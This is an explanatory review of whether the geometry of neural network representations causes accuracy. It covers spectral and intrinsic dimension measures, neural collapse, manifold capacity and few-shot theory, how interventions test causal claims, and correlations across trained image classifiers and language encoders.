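# Whether representation geometry causes accuracy in neural networks, and how interventions test it

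## Representation geometry and what it means to say it causes accuracy

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a prediction by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called its activations. A layer's activations for one input form a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis for each number in the list. Several thousand inputs give a cloud of points. Representation geometry is the shape of that cloud, meaning how many dimensions it fills, how evenly it fills them, and how tightly the points of each class (all the cats, for example) bunch together.

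Researchers have measured these shapes in hundreds of trained networks, and some of the measurements correlate well with accuracy. It is harder to find out whether the shape helps make a network accurate or merely occurs alongside whatever does.

### From activations to accuracy

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe the usual picture of a classifier. The layers before the last compute a function h, which turns an input x into a vector h(x). The last layer, called the readout, has a vector of weights w and a constant b for each class. It computes the score w·h(x) + b for each class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. The readout can only divide the space of these vectors with flat boundaries, so any classes that flat boundaries can't separate in the input have to be made separable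 by the earlier layers. This is the intuitive reason to expect the shape of the cloud of vectors h(x) to affect accuracy.

Training adjusts the weights of all the layers to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions miss on a set of labelled examples. Training accuracy is the share of those examples that the network gets right, and test accuracy is the share it gets right on fresh examples from the same source. The causal question is about test accuracy. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) defines the generalisation gap as the expected loss on the whole data distribution minus the average loss on the training set. A small gap does not imply high accuracy, since a network that guesses at random has almost no gap. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, though, the gap in accuracy and the test accuracy can each be calculated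 from the other.

In grokking, a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half took nearly a million steps to reach that level.

### Measures based on the spectrum

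Most measures of shape start from the spectrum, which is the list of eigenvalues, in descending order, of the covariance matrix of a layer's activations over a set of inputs. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along one direction. The first direction is the one along which the activations vary most, and each later direction is the one with the most variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

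The effective dimension, or participation ratio, is the square of the spectrum's sum divided by the sum of its squares. For a spectrum of 4, 1, 1, it is (4 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2. The cloud extends in three directions but is about as spread out as one that fills two evenly. The measure equals the full number of axes when the variance is uniform and approaches 1 when a single direction holds nearly all of it (Yadav, 2026, *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*). It never exceeds the rank, which is the number of directions with any variance, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a "softer" version of that count.

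Papers define effective rank less consistently. In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli divide each singular value of a matrix by the sum of them all, compute the entropy of the resulting shares (which is larger the more even they are), and raise e to that power. For centred activations, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so variances of 4, 1 and 1 give singular values in the ratio 2 to 1 to 1, and the effective rank is about 2.83. Other papers use the variances themselves in the same calculation, which gives 2.38. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, reports one rank of each kind, and the two also differ in whether the data are centred and standardised first. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the effective dimension never exceeds the entropy-based count computed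 from the same variances. The two are equal when all the non-zero variances are equal.

*No Representation, No Trust* (2024) collects threshold counts, such as the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the variance or the number of singular values above some cut-off. If the cut-off is an absolute number, the count can fall when every activation shrinks by the same factor, even though the shape of the cloud of activations has not changed.

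*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) defines a cloud of vectors as isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix, meaning that variance is equal in every direction and the axes are uncorrelated. Much of the older work on language models instead used the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors. That average approaches 1 when the cloud's mean is far from the origin and drops to 0 when the mean is zero, whatever the cloud's shape, so it doesn't measure isotropy in this sense.

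Rudman and Eickhoff's measure, IsoScore\*, rescales the spectrum, takes its distance from a perfectly flat one, and maps the result onto a scale from 0 to 1. For a cloud in d dimensions, the score simplifies to (effective dimension − 1)/(d − 1), so a penalty on IsoScore\* acts on the same property as a penalty on effective dimension.

| Measure | Working for the spectrum 4, 1, 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|
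| Effective dimension | 36/18 | 2 |
| Entropy-based rank, from variances | shares 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2.38 |
| Entropy-based rank, from singular values | shares 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.83 |
| Directions needed for 99% of variance | all three | 3 |
| IsoScore\* | (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) | 0.5 |

All of these measures depend on the sample. Rudman and Eickhoff drew small batches from a 768-dimensional distribution whose true score they knew. The earlier version of the score came out far too low unless the batch had many more points than the space had dimensions. To correct this, they blended each batch's covariance with one from a much larger sample.

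### Intrinsic dimension

Points spaced evenly around a circle have an effective dimension of 2, because they vary equally along two axes. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the circle, is 1, because the angle is enough. Intrinsic dimension can't be computed from the spectrum, which only measures variance along straight directions.

The usual estimator of intrinsic dimension comes from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the share of points with a ratio below μ is F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d). Density cancels out of the ratio because crowding the points together shrinks both distances alike, provided that the density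 is roughly constant out to the second neighbour. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a line, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Rearranging the formula gives −log(1 − F(μ)) = d·log μ, so d can be estimated by plotting the left side against log μ for all the points and taking the slope of a straight line fitted through the origin.

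On 2,500 points from a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the method gave 2.01. On a heavy-tailed cloud in 20 dimensions it gave 6.05, because a few extreme ratios lowered the slope of the fitted line. After Facco and colleagues discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios, it gave 22.16, and they adopted that trimming as standard. Noise is the more serious weakness. When they added slight noise in 20 extra directions to a flat plane, the estimate stayed at 2 with around 1,000 points but rose as they added more, because the nearest neighbours were then close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them. An estimate of intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the sample size, and two networks are comparable only if both estimates use the same number of inputs.

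### Neural collapse

The measures so far ignore the class labels. Neural collapse depends on them. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image datasets, continued long after the training error had vanished, and found four things happening together in the final activations:

- NC1: the activations of each class shrink towards their class mean, so that variation within a class vanishes.
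- NC2: the class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible. With three classes the angles are 120 degrees; with C classes the cosine between any two means is −1/(C − 1).
- NC3: the readout's weight vectors line up with the class means, up to a common scale.
- NC4: the readout ends up choosing whichever class has the nearest mean.

Experiments often track a single number instead of all four conditions. For each pair of classes, Han and colleagues divide the spread within the two classes by the squared distance between their means, then add up the results. A low total means the clusters are tight and well separated.

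Collapse also fixes the spectrum. If the C classes are of equal size and all four conditions hold exactly, the cloud has equal variance in C − 1 directions and none in the others, so its effective dimension is C − 1. For a ten-class task this is nine, however easy or hard the task is. An experiment that pushes a network towards collapse therefore also changes its effective dimension.

### The causal question

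On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. In the standard example, a barometer's reading predicts storms, but moving the needle by hand does not cause one, because air pressure drives both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for a change to count as an intervention, and they apply directly to geometry. The intervention must be the only thing that sets the geometry. It must not affect accuracy by a route that bypasses the geometry. It must not be caused by anything that affects accuracy by another route. And it must leave the other causes of accuracy unchanged. The entry illustrates a bypass with a drug trial in which giving a pill speeds recovery although the drug itself does nothing. Geometry causes accuracy, in this sense, if changing it while holding other routes fixed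 changes accuracy.

Training choices such as architecture, data, learning rate, length of training and weight decay (a steady pull of all the weights towards zero) affect a network's representation geometry. They also affect accuracy through other routes, such as the size of the weights, which features of the input the network picks up, or how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. The dispute is over whether geometry itself affects accuracy. Even if it does not, the two will be correlated across networks, because the training choices change both.

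In their grokking experiments, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed to generalise, compared with most of the other training variations they tried. They also plotted the output weights and saw the structure of the arithmetic, such as the circle of numbers in modular addition, more clearly in networks trained with weight decay. Structure and generalisation could have increased together because one causes the other, or because weight decay separately causes both.

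Timing gives limited evidence about whether geometry causes accuracy. In grokking, a network generalises long after it fits its training data, and Han and colleagues found that class clustering had already begun to tighten while their networks were still memorising. So clustering alone was not enough to bring generalisation. But they add that two things that change together may share a cause or may both follow from generalisation, so they also ran interventions.

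An intervention on geometry can also affect accuracy in other ways. For example, a penalty added to the loss to change the geometry can also change the size of the weights or interfere with optimising the task loss. Separating these side effects, which are like a placebo effect, from the effect of geometry requires controls, such as a sham penalty of matched strength.

A null result also needs care, because geometry can affect accuracy even when an intervention on it leaves accuracy unchanged. The encyclopedia entry describes a system in which X affects Y directly and also through Z, and the two effects cancel exactly. Intervening on X alone then doesn't change Y, even though X is a direct cause of Y. A penalty that removes noise and useful signal in equal measure would produce the same null result.

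### Prediction, necessity and improvement

Papers on geometry tend to slide between three claims that need different evidence.

The predictive claim is that we can predict a network's accuracy from its representation geometry, and correlations are enough to support it. Across 52 pretrained image classifiers, Yadav found that the effective dimension of the final representation correlates with accuracy at up to 0.75 after adjusting for model size. Earlier work had reported that final-layer intrinsic dimension also predicts accuracy. Such predictions can be useful for choosing between models even if geometry has no effect on accuracy.

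The necessity claim is that a network cannot be accurate without the property, so one accurate network that lacks it refutes the claim. Han and colleagues report that networks they kept from collapsing generalised as well as the others, which is evidence against the necessity of collapse. Collapse could still contribute to accuracy in the networks that have it, because there can be several ways to reach the same accuracy. Even if a property is necessary, more of it isn't always better. For example, a readout cannot separate two classes whose activations coincide, so some distance between class means is necessary, but past a certain point extra distance may not improve accuracy.

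The improvement claim is that changing the geometry in a stated direction raises accuracy. This is the claim that matters for designing a training method, and testing it requires an intervention that moves the geometry in that direction. Rudman and Eickhoff make such a claim, reporting that lowering isotropy during fine-tuning tended to improve results for three language models across nine tasks, contrary to the prevailing view that isotropy helps. Their isotropy score is a rescaled effective dimension, so lowering effective dimension tended to help their models, whereas higher effective dimension went with higher accuracy across Yadav's classifiers. These findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of network and Rudman and Eickhoff's penalty acted on all layers at once. But nobody could have inferred from the correlation which direction of change would improve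 accuracy.

Conflating these claims leads to overstatement. Papyan and colleagues wrote that the collapsed geometry "confers important benefits, including better generalization performance", citing as evidence that test error kept falling as collapse progressed. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) later showed several settings where more collapse on the training data accompanied worse test performance.

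Yadav goes further and claims "bidirectional causality" from two manipulations. Adding noise lowered accuracy, but noise destroys information regardless of its effect on the spectrum. Projecting the activations onto the directions that hold 95% of the variance, which the paper describes as improving the geometry, changed accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points on average. If anything, this is evidence against the claim that improving the geometry improves accuracy, at least for small changes in geometry.

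### Many ways to set one number

Even an experimenter who has settled on the improvement claim and has good controls faces a difficulty, because geometry is a summary of the activations. Effective dimension, for example, is a single number computed from thousands of activations, and countless arrangements of them give the same value.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use an invented example about cholesterol to show that changing a variable may have no single effect. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A doctor can bring the total to "medium" with high LDL and low HDL, which makes the probability of disease 0.8, or with low LDL and high HDL, which makes it 0.1. Their figures imply a probability of about 0.48 for the untreated population, so bringing the total to "medium" can greatly raise or lower the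 risk. A randomised trial would not expose the problem, because it would measure only the effect of whichever drug the doctors happened to use. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) applies the example to the brain, where some neural activity slows a response and other activity sharpens attention, so "average activity" has no single effect on reaction time.

The spectrum 4, 1, 1 behaves in the same way. Suppose the third direction carries all the information about the class and the other two carry irrelevant variation. Deleting either the second or the third direction leaves variances of 4 and 1 and an effective dimension of 25/17, about 1.47. Any measure computed from the spectrum is therefore the same in both cases, but accuracy is unchanged when the second direction is deleted and falls to chance when the third is.

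An intervention can change the spectrum without changing any of the network's scores or predictions. It does this by stretching or squeezing the activations along any directions, without flattening any, and multiplying the readout's weights by the inverse transformation. The effective dimension can then take almost any value between 1 and the number of directions in which the activations originally varied. The spectrum can therefore affect accuracy only through something this compensation leaves out, such as a readout that stays fixed or the way training proceeds from the new starting point.

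*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) concludes from toy models of averages that both the size and the direction of causation between summary variables can depend on which actions are available. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) identifies when changing an average has a single, well-defined effect in a linear system. An experimenter can lower the average of two units by 1 by lowering both by 1, or only the first by 2, or only the second by 2. If all such changes are allowed, lowering the average has a single effect only when every unit has the same effect. If the experimenter may only shift all the units together, the effect is always the weighted average of the individual effects. Effective dimension is not a linear average, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, but a similar ambiguity can be avoided in the same way. "Lowering effective dimension" may not have a definite effect until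 we specify how it is lowered, for example with a particular penalty, in a particular layer, from the start of training.

The general claim is demanding but could still be supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "if an intervention set X to x, Y would be y" as a statement about all such interventions, within the relevant background conditions. In a second version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, disease depends only on the total, so every way of reaching "medium" gives the same probability of disease, 0.3. The corresponding test for geometry is to bring a network to the same effective dimension by several unrelated methods and see whether accuracy changes by the same amount each time.

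## What theory says about geometry and accuracy

A readout can compensate for a stretched representation, so a theory that ties geometry to accuracy needs an assumption that rules this out. Even the direction of geometry's effect on accuracy depends on which assumption the theory makes.

### Stretching a representation without changing its predictions

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows that the readout can compensate exactly for any invertible linear change to the activations. Let h be the activation vector for an input, W the readout's weight matrix, and D any invertible matrix. If h becomes Dh and W becomes WD⁻¹, the scores are WD⁻¹Dh = Wh, so they don't change. This holds for every input, including inputs that weren't in the training data.

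A layer with three uncorrelated coordinates whose variances are 4, 1 and 1 has an effective dimension of 2. Halving the first coordinate makes all three variances 1 and raises the effective dimension to 3, but doubling the readout's weights on that coordinate leaves every output score unchanged. Multiplying the original first coordinate by five instead, and dividing its readout weights by five, gives variances of 100, 1 and 1 and an effective dimension of about 1.04. All three networks produce the same scores, so they have the same test accuracy despite their different effective dimensions.

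Whitening, which sets D to the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, makes any representation with variance in every direction perfectly isotropic. The general argument requires a linear map directly after the representation. Between layers of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, most choices of D fail because they do not commute with the nonlinearity. Rescaling individual neurons by positive factors, such as halving the first coordinate, still works.

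Cain tried this on a small network trained on handwritten digits and on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Every prediction stayed the same, and the scores changed by about one part in 100,000, which is rounding error. The cosine similarity between pairs of activation vectors shifted by 0.13 on average in the first network and 0.05 in the second.

### What the readout cannot undo

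The transformation also changed which activation vectors were nearest neighbours in Cain's networks. Cain compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation and found an average overlap of 0.72. This measure divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of different neighbours across both lists, so 0.72 means that about eight in ten stayed the same. Cain overstates the change by reading it as 28% of neighbours. A readout that labels an input by its nearest neighbours has no weights that could compensate for stretching the representation, so stretching can change its predictions.

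Noise inside the network also breaks the equivalence. Suppose we add random noise of the same size to every activation after the stretch. The readout weights on the halved coordinate have doubled, so noise there now contributes four times as much variance to the scores. The stretch doesn't change the effect of noise in the input, because the network still computes the same function.

Further learning is another exception. Halving the first coordinate halves both the gradient for a weight on that coordinate and the effect on the score of changing that weight. One step of gradient descent therefore moves the function only a quarter as far along that coordinate. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, also imposes four times the penalty for the same contribution to the score. A readout trained afresh on the rescaled representation, from limited data, may therefore not exactly undo the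 rescaling, and its predictions on new inputs can then differ.

### Function and representation in linear networks

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied how much representation geometry can vary while accuracy stays the same, using a network simple enough to solve. The network has two layers and no nonlinearity, so the hidden activations are W₁x and the outputs are W₂W₁x. They derived a formula for every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error. Within this set, the hidden layer is almost unconstrained. In one example, they arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while the outputs remained optimal.

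They then found that neither good performance on unseen data nor robustness to input noise forces the hidden layer to reflect the task. Among the networks with minimal training error, those that do best on a second dataset satisfy a condition on the product W₂W₁ alone, so the hidden activations do not indicate which network generalises better. Robustness to input noise also depends only on this product, because the expected extra loss is proportional to its squared size.

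With suitably scaled noise in the weights, the expected loss rises with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the total squared size of the hidden activations on the training inputs X plus that of the readout weights. Minimising this sum fixes the dot product between every pair of hidden activations, and these dot products determine the spectrum. The training data therefore determine the geometry completely, apart from rotations and reflections.

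Minimising the sum of the squared weights, as weight decay encourages, also fixes the geometry, usually to something slightly different. In these linear networks, weight decay can therefore produce a characteristic spectrum even though a network with a different spectrum computes the same function and has the same test accuracy. This is an exact example of a training choice shaping geometry without the geometry affecting accuracy.

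Braun and colleagues checked the pattern in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits from eight random starting points. They altered the trained networks in four ways, including rescaling neurons, duplicating them, and adding neurons with no outgoing connections. None of the alterations raised test error when there was almost no noise. With noise in the weights, test error rose faster in the rescaled and enlarged networks than in the originals, though the duplicated neurons partly averaged out the noise.

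They also let a linear network wander at random through solutions with the same outputs. A separate linear decoder, fitted to the hidden layer at the start and then held fixed, soon lost accuracy. Experiments that edit activations without changing the later layers put those layers in the same position as this decoder.

### Counting the directions that carry a concept

The coordinate problem also affects measures that use labels. A common way to estimate how many dimensions a concept occupies is to fit a linear classifier for it, delete the direction the classifier uses, and repeat until no classifier succeeds. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of deletions can change when an invertible map changes the coordinates.

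In their example, the label is the sign of a random number S, and N is independent noise. If the activations are (S, N), deleting the first coordinate removes the concept, so the count is one. Shearing the representation changes the activations to (S + aN, N), where a is any nonzero number. A linear classifier recovers S by subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −a). Deleting that direction leaves only the component along (a, 1), which is proportional to aS + (1 + a²)N. This component still correlates with S, so a second classifier succeeds and the count is two. The concept still depends on one variable, and a single well-chosen deletion would still remove it.

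In simulations with large samples, the procedure stopped after one deletion in all 20 runs without a shear, but needed at least two in all 20 runs at each of five shear strengths. The count stays the same only if the experimenter transforms the measure of angle and length and the classifier's penalty along with the activations. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) contains a similar result for weight updates built as a product of two thin matrices. Deleting one component can remove a small piece of the update or an arbitrarily large one, depending on how one factors the same product. The accuracy drop after deleting "one dimension" therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

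### Manifold capacity

Two theories from statistical physics derive accuracy, or something close to it, from the shape of each class manifold, which is the set of activation vectors that inputs of one class produce.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, consider P class manifolds in N-dimensional space. They give each manifold a random label, +1 or −1, and look for a flat boundary through the origin that puts every point of every manifold on the correct side. The capacity α is the largest ratio P/N at which such a boundary exists with high probability.

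If each manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2. If each fills a flat D-dimensional subspace that extends without limit, the boundary's weight vector has to be perpendicular to all D directions of every manifold, which uses up PD of the N dimensions available. The capacity then falls to 2/(1 + 2D), or about 0.095 for ten dimensions. All other cases lie between these limits. For high-dimensional manifolds that are not too small, meaning that R√D is well above 1, the capacity is approximately

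α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D

where R is the manifold's radius relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. With 10,000 axes, a radius of 1 and 100 dimensions, the formula allows about 200 classes. Halving the radius raises this to 500, and halving the dimension instead raises it to 400.

R and D here describe only the points that determine the best boundary, averaged over the possible arrangements of the other manifolds, so they need not equal the radius and effective dimension of the whole class. For small ellipsoids, though, D is given by the effective dimension formula applied to the squared lengths of the ellipsoid's axes.

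The formula assumes that the manifolds have random, unrelated orientations and that P and N are very large. The first assumption keeps it consistent with the rescaling argument. An invertible linear map cannot change whether a flat boundary separates two sets of points, so it cannot change a representation's true capacity. The map can change the measured radius and dimension, but it also stretches every manifold along the same directions, so their orientations are no longer unrelated and the formula no longer applies. The theory therefore supports comparing representations with randomly oriented classes, but it does not imply that squeezing one network's activations will make its classes easier to separate.

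Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) point out in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that capacity is also not the same as test accuracy. As a proxy for test accuracy, they propose the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest manifold points. For a ratio α below capacity, the largest achievable margin is √((1 + R²)/α) − R√D. At a fixed radius and number of classes, it shrinks as D rises. A wide margin is a good reason to expect accuracy on new inputs, but the capacity calculation does not derive that accuracy from the margin.

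### Few-shot learning

In the second theory, higher dimension within a class reduces error. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, study a network that has finished training and now has to distinguish two new classes from m examples of each. The readout averages the m activation vectors of each class into a prototype and assigns a test input to the class with the nearer prototype. The error on class a is H(SNR), the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio SNR, where approximately

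SNR = ½ · [s + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(mD) + o_b/m + o_a)

The signal s is the squared distance between the two class centres, divided by R_a², the mean squared distance of class a's points from their centre. The next term is a bias that arises when the classes differ in size. D is the effective dimension of class a alone. The overlaps o_a and o_b measure how much each class varies along the line joining the two centres.

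Suppose that the classes are equally large, s is 0.2, m is 5, and the overlaps are negligible. Increasing the number of dimensions from 20 to 80 then raises the SNR from 1 to 2 and lowers the error from about 16% to about 2.3%.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 classes, using 1,000 new classes. The prototype readout distinguished between pairs of new classes with 98.6% accuracy when given five examples of each class, and 92.0% when given one. The formula's predictions closely matched the errors on individual pairs, including pairs where one class was misclassified more often than the other. For example, when choosing between two flowers after one example of each, the readout correctly identified 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos. The formula's bias term accounts for this difference.

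Despite the good fit, the main influence on accuracy varies between systems. Using the same four quantities, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) found in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* that differences in accuracy followed the distance between class centres across brain regions, but followed dimension across most layers of deep networks.

This readout compares distances and cannot reweight coordinates, so rescaling a coordinate can raise or lower its error. For example, if both classes have within-class variances of 4, 1 and 1, halving the first coordinate raises D from 2 to 3. If the class centres differ only along the second coordinate, the signal doubles, because the total within-class variance halves while the distance between centres stays the same. If they differ only along the first, the signal halves. The formula gives a lower error after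 rescaling in the first case and a higher error in the second.

### Why the two theories disagree about dimension

Capacity depends on the worst point in each class, whereas few-shot error depends on typical points. If a class's points lie on a sphere of radius R that spans D of the N available dimensions, then along a readout direction unrelated to the class, the farthest point is about R√(D/N) from the centre, which grows with D. A typical point is only about R/√N from the centre along that direction, regardless of D. Capacity requires even the farthest point to be on the correct side of the decision boundary, so extra dimensions reduce capacity.

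In few-shot learning, the readout direction is computed from the examples. The average of m examples deviates from the true class centre by about R/√m, in a random direction within the class's D dimensions. A test point deviates from the centre by R, in another random direction. These directions are closer to perpendicular when D is larger, and the dot product of the two deviations is typically about R²/√(mD) in size. This dot product is the noise that produces the 1/(mD) term, so extra dimensions improve accuracy. The benefit fades as m grows, because averaging over many examples also removes this noise.

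The benefit of higher dimension fades with more examples, but this does not mean that higher dimension becomes harmful. *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a student project by Kishida, argues that it does hurt when there are many examples, because the overlap between within-class variation and the line joining the class centres grows in proportion to D/N. In Kishida's simulations, however, the error kept falling below the predicted floor. Kishida attributes this to a missing factor of 1/D, and with that factor included, the overlap no longer grows with dimension. Sorscher and colleagues report that the overlap decreases as dimension rises.

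Neither theory predicts whether higher dimension should raise or lower the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. Such a network usually has far more than a handful of examples per class, which removes most of the few-shot advantage. Capacity, in turn, is only a proxy for test accuracy, which is an average over inputs. Both theories also concern the dimension of each class separately, but the effective dimension that Yadav correlated with accuracy comes from the spectrum of all the inputs together, which mixes spread within classes with spread between them.

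### Isotropy and clusters

Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that a set of points cannot be isotropic and also contain well-defined clusters. Good clustering, they reason, requires small distances within each class and large ones between classes, whereas isotropy requires large distances between all pairs of points. A linear classifier scores better when the classes are well clustered, so training one should make a representation less isotropic.

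The reasoning is too general, because the sum of squared distances between all pairs measures the size of a cloud of points, while isotropy depends only on how evenly the variance is spread. For example, three classes of equal size, each collapsed to its own corner of an equilateral triangle, are perfectly clustered and also perfectly isotropic in the plane of the triangle.

The conflict comes from unused dimensions. Under full neural collapse, C equal classes vary in only C − 1 directions, so their IsoScore\* in d dimensions is (C − 2)/(d − 1). Ten classes in 768 dimensions score about 0.01, and two classes score zero. Most classifiers have many more activations per layer than classes, so the conclusion holds in practice even though its proof fails.

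The conflict between isotropy and clustering held in the four language tasks that Mickus and Attieh tried. They treated the embeddings as adjustable parameters and trained them together with a linear classifier for 1,000 steps. Isotropy fell as clustering improved, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. They measured only the training points, so the results show how the training objective affects geometry but not what happens to test accuracy. Mickus and Attieh acknowledge that enforcing isotropy could be a reasonable regulariser, because it keeps a representation from becoming tied to one set of classes. Much of the evidence in favour of isotropic embeddings comes from tasks that rank texts by similarity, where tight clusters would make ranking harder.

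The conflict is one possible explanation for Rudman and Eickhoff's result that lowering isotropy tended to help fine-tuned language models, but only if tighter clusters on the training data also improve predictions on new data.

### When neural collapse accompanies good generalisation

Most theory of neural collapse cannot address that condition. It treats the final activations as free variables, as though a network could map each training example to any point, and shows that the collapsed arrangement minimises the penalised loss. The calculation doesn't use the inputs, so it gives no predictions for new inputs.

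In *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, Hong and Ling (2024) include the data that unconstrained-features models leave out. They analyse ReLU networks with two or three layers, trained with penalties on the readout weights and the final activations, and determine when the best possible solution is collapsed. With two layers, this depends on the dimension of the data, the number of examples and the signal-to-noise ratio (the distance between classes relative to the spread within them). A wide enough first layer guarantees collapse in three-layer networks, but extra width does not guarantee it in two-layer networks.

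One analysis shows that when each class is a Gaussian cloud, generalisation depends mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio, even when collapse occurs. If the ratio is too low, a fully collapsed network can still generalise badly. For example, suppose two equally common classes have unit spread and centres 0.2 apart. The clouds almost coincide, so no classifier can exceed about 54% accuracy on new inputs. A wide three-layer network can still map every training example to a single point for its class. The analysis covers only the best possible solution, not whether gradient descent reaches it.

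A high signal-to-noise ratio makes good accuracy possible, but it doesn't show that collapse causes that accuracy. Han and colleagues describe a network that collapses its training set perfectly but maps test inputs to the wrong class's point. Such a network is easy to construct when the inputs are discrete. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, collapse makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the readout weights. Forcing a network to collapse can therefore also change this sensitivity, which might itself affect accuracy.

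## Comparisons across trained models

Theory doesn't determine whether an accurate classifier's representations should have a higher or lower dimension, so researchers have looked for patterns in trained networks. Some measure models released by others, which differ in architecture, data and training method at once. Others train their own models and change one setting at a time, which shows whether a setting that changes the geometry also changes accuracy.

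### Dimension and accuracy in released models

In 2019, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues found in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across the layers of a trained network. Across networks, lower dimension in the last hidden layer predicted higher test accuracy. The pattern was absent from untrained networks and from networks trained on random labels. A network can fit random labels perfectly without learning anything that generalises, so low dimension is not just a by-product of fitting the training set.

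Linear methods such as principal component analysis, which count straight directions, did not show the pattern either. Ansuini and colleagues took this to mean that networks that generalise represent data on low-dimensional but curved surfaces.

Yadav used a linear measure, effective dimension, and found a pattern with the opposite sign. The 52 image classifiers compared come from 13 architecture families, have between 1.2 million and 306 million parameters, and score between 58% and 86% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet's validation images, the effective dimension of the final representation correlates with accuracy at 0.50. To adjust for size, Yadav predicted both quantities from the logarithm of the parameter count and correlated what was left over, which raised the correlation to 0.67. Measuring the geometry on CIFAR-10 images instead gave a higher figure,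 0.75.

This adjustment removes only the effect of size. The VGG networks have over 130 million parameters and reach at most 74% accuracy, while the much newer EfficientNetV2 networks are smaller and reach 82% to 86%. Designers changed many things between the two families, and any of these changes could have affected both dimension and accuracy. After the same adjustment, the number of layers correlates with accuracy at 0.61, almost as strongly as effective dimension does. Yadav did not adjust for depth, family or training recipe.

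Yadav also trained 11 networks on CIFAR-10. Their effective dimensions ranged from 1.9 for the least accurate (84.0%) to 4.2 for the most accurate (95.3%), and the published figures give a correlation of about 0.98 between dimension and accuracy. A ResNet18 in this group reached 94.4% with an effective dimension of 4.1. Another ResNet18, which Yadav trained on the same data for the later noise and projection experiments, reached only 86.8% with an effective dimension of 9.8, which doesn't fit the trend if both dimensions describe the same layer.

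### Why the sign reverses

The correlation between effective dimension and accuracy changes sign within Yadav's paper. Yadav fine-tuned eight language encoders to label sentences as positive or negative. Encoders are models such as BERT that read a whole text to classify it. The best encoder reached 95.3% accuracy with an effective dimension of 1.27, and the worst reached 83.5% with 4.43. The correlation was −0.96 across all eight, or −0.90 after adjusting for size, and −0.94 across four encoders on a task with three classes.

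The number of classes may explain the reversal. Under full neural collapse, effective dimension is one less than the number of classes: 1 for the two-class task, 2 for the three-class task, 9 for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. As accuracy rises, the effective dimension of the two-class encoders falls towards 1, while that of the 11 CIFAR-10 networks rises towards 9 but stays below it. The best three-class encoder has an effective dimension of 1.89. If more accurate networks are closer to collapse, effective dimension should fall as accuracy rises on tasks with few classes, and rise with accuracy on tasks with many. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models, which would involve training the same architectures on tasks with different numbers of classes.

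Yadav proposes a second measure, total compression, which is the logarithm of the final layer's effective dimension divided by the first layer's. Across the 52 classifiers, it correlates with accuracy at −0.65, which Yadav interprets as more accurate networks compressing more. But the more accurate classifiers also have a higher final dimension, so their first-layer dimension must be higher by an even larger factor. The correlation may therefore be due more to the first layer than to compression. Among the eight encoders, the correlation is −0.60. Yadav reports this as significant at the 1% level, but with eight models the p-value is about 0.12.

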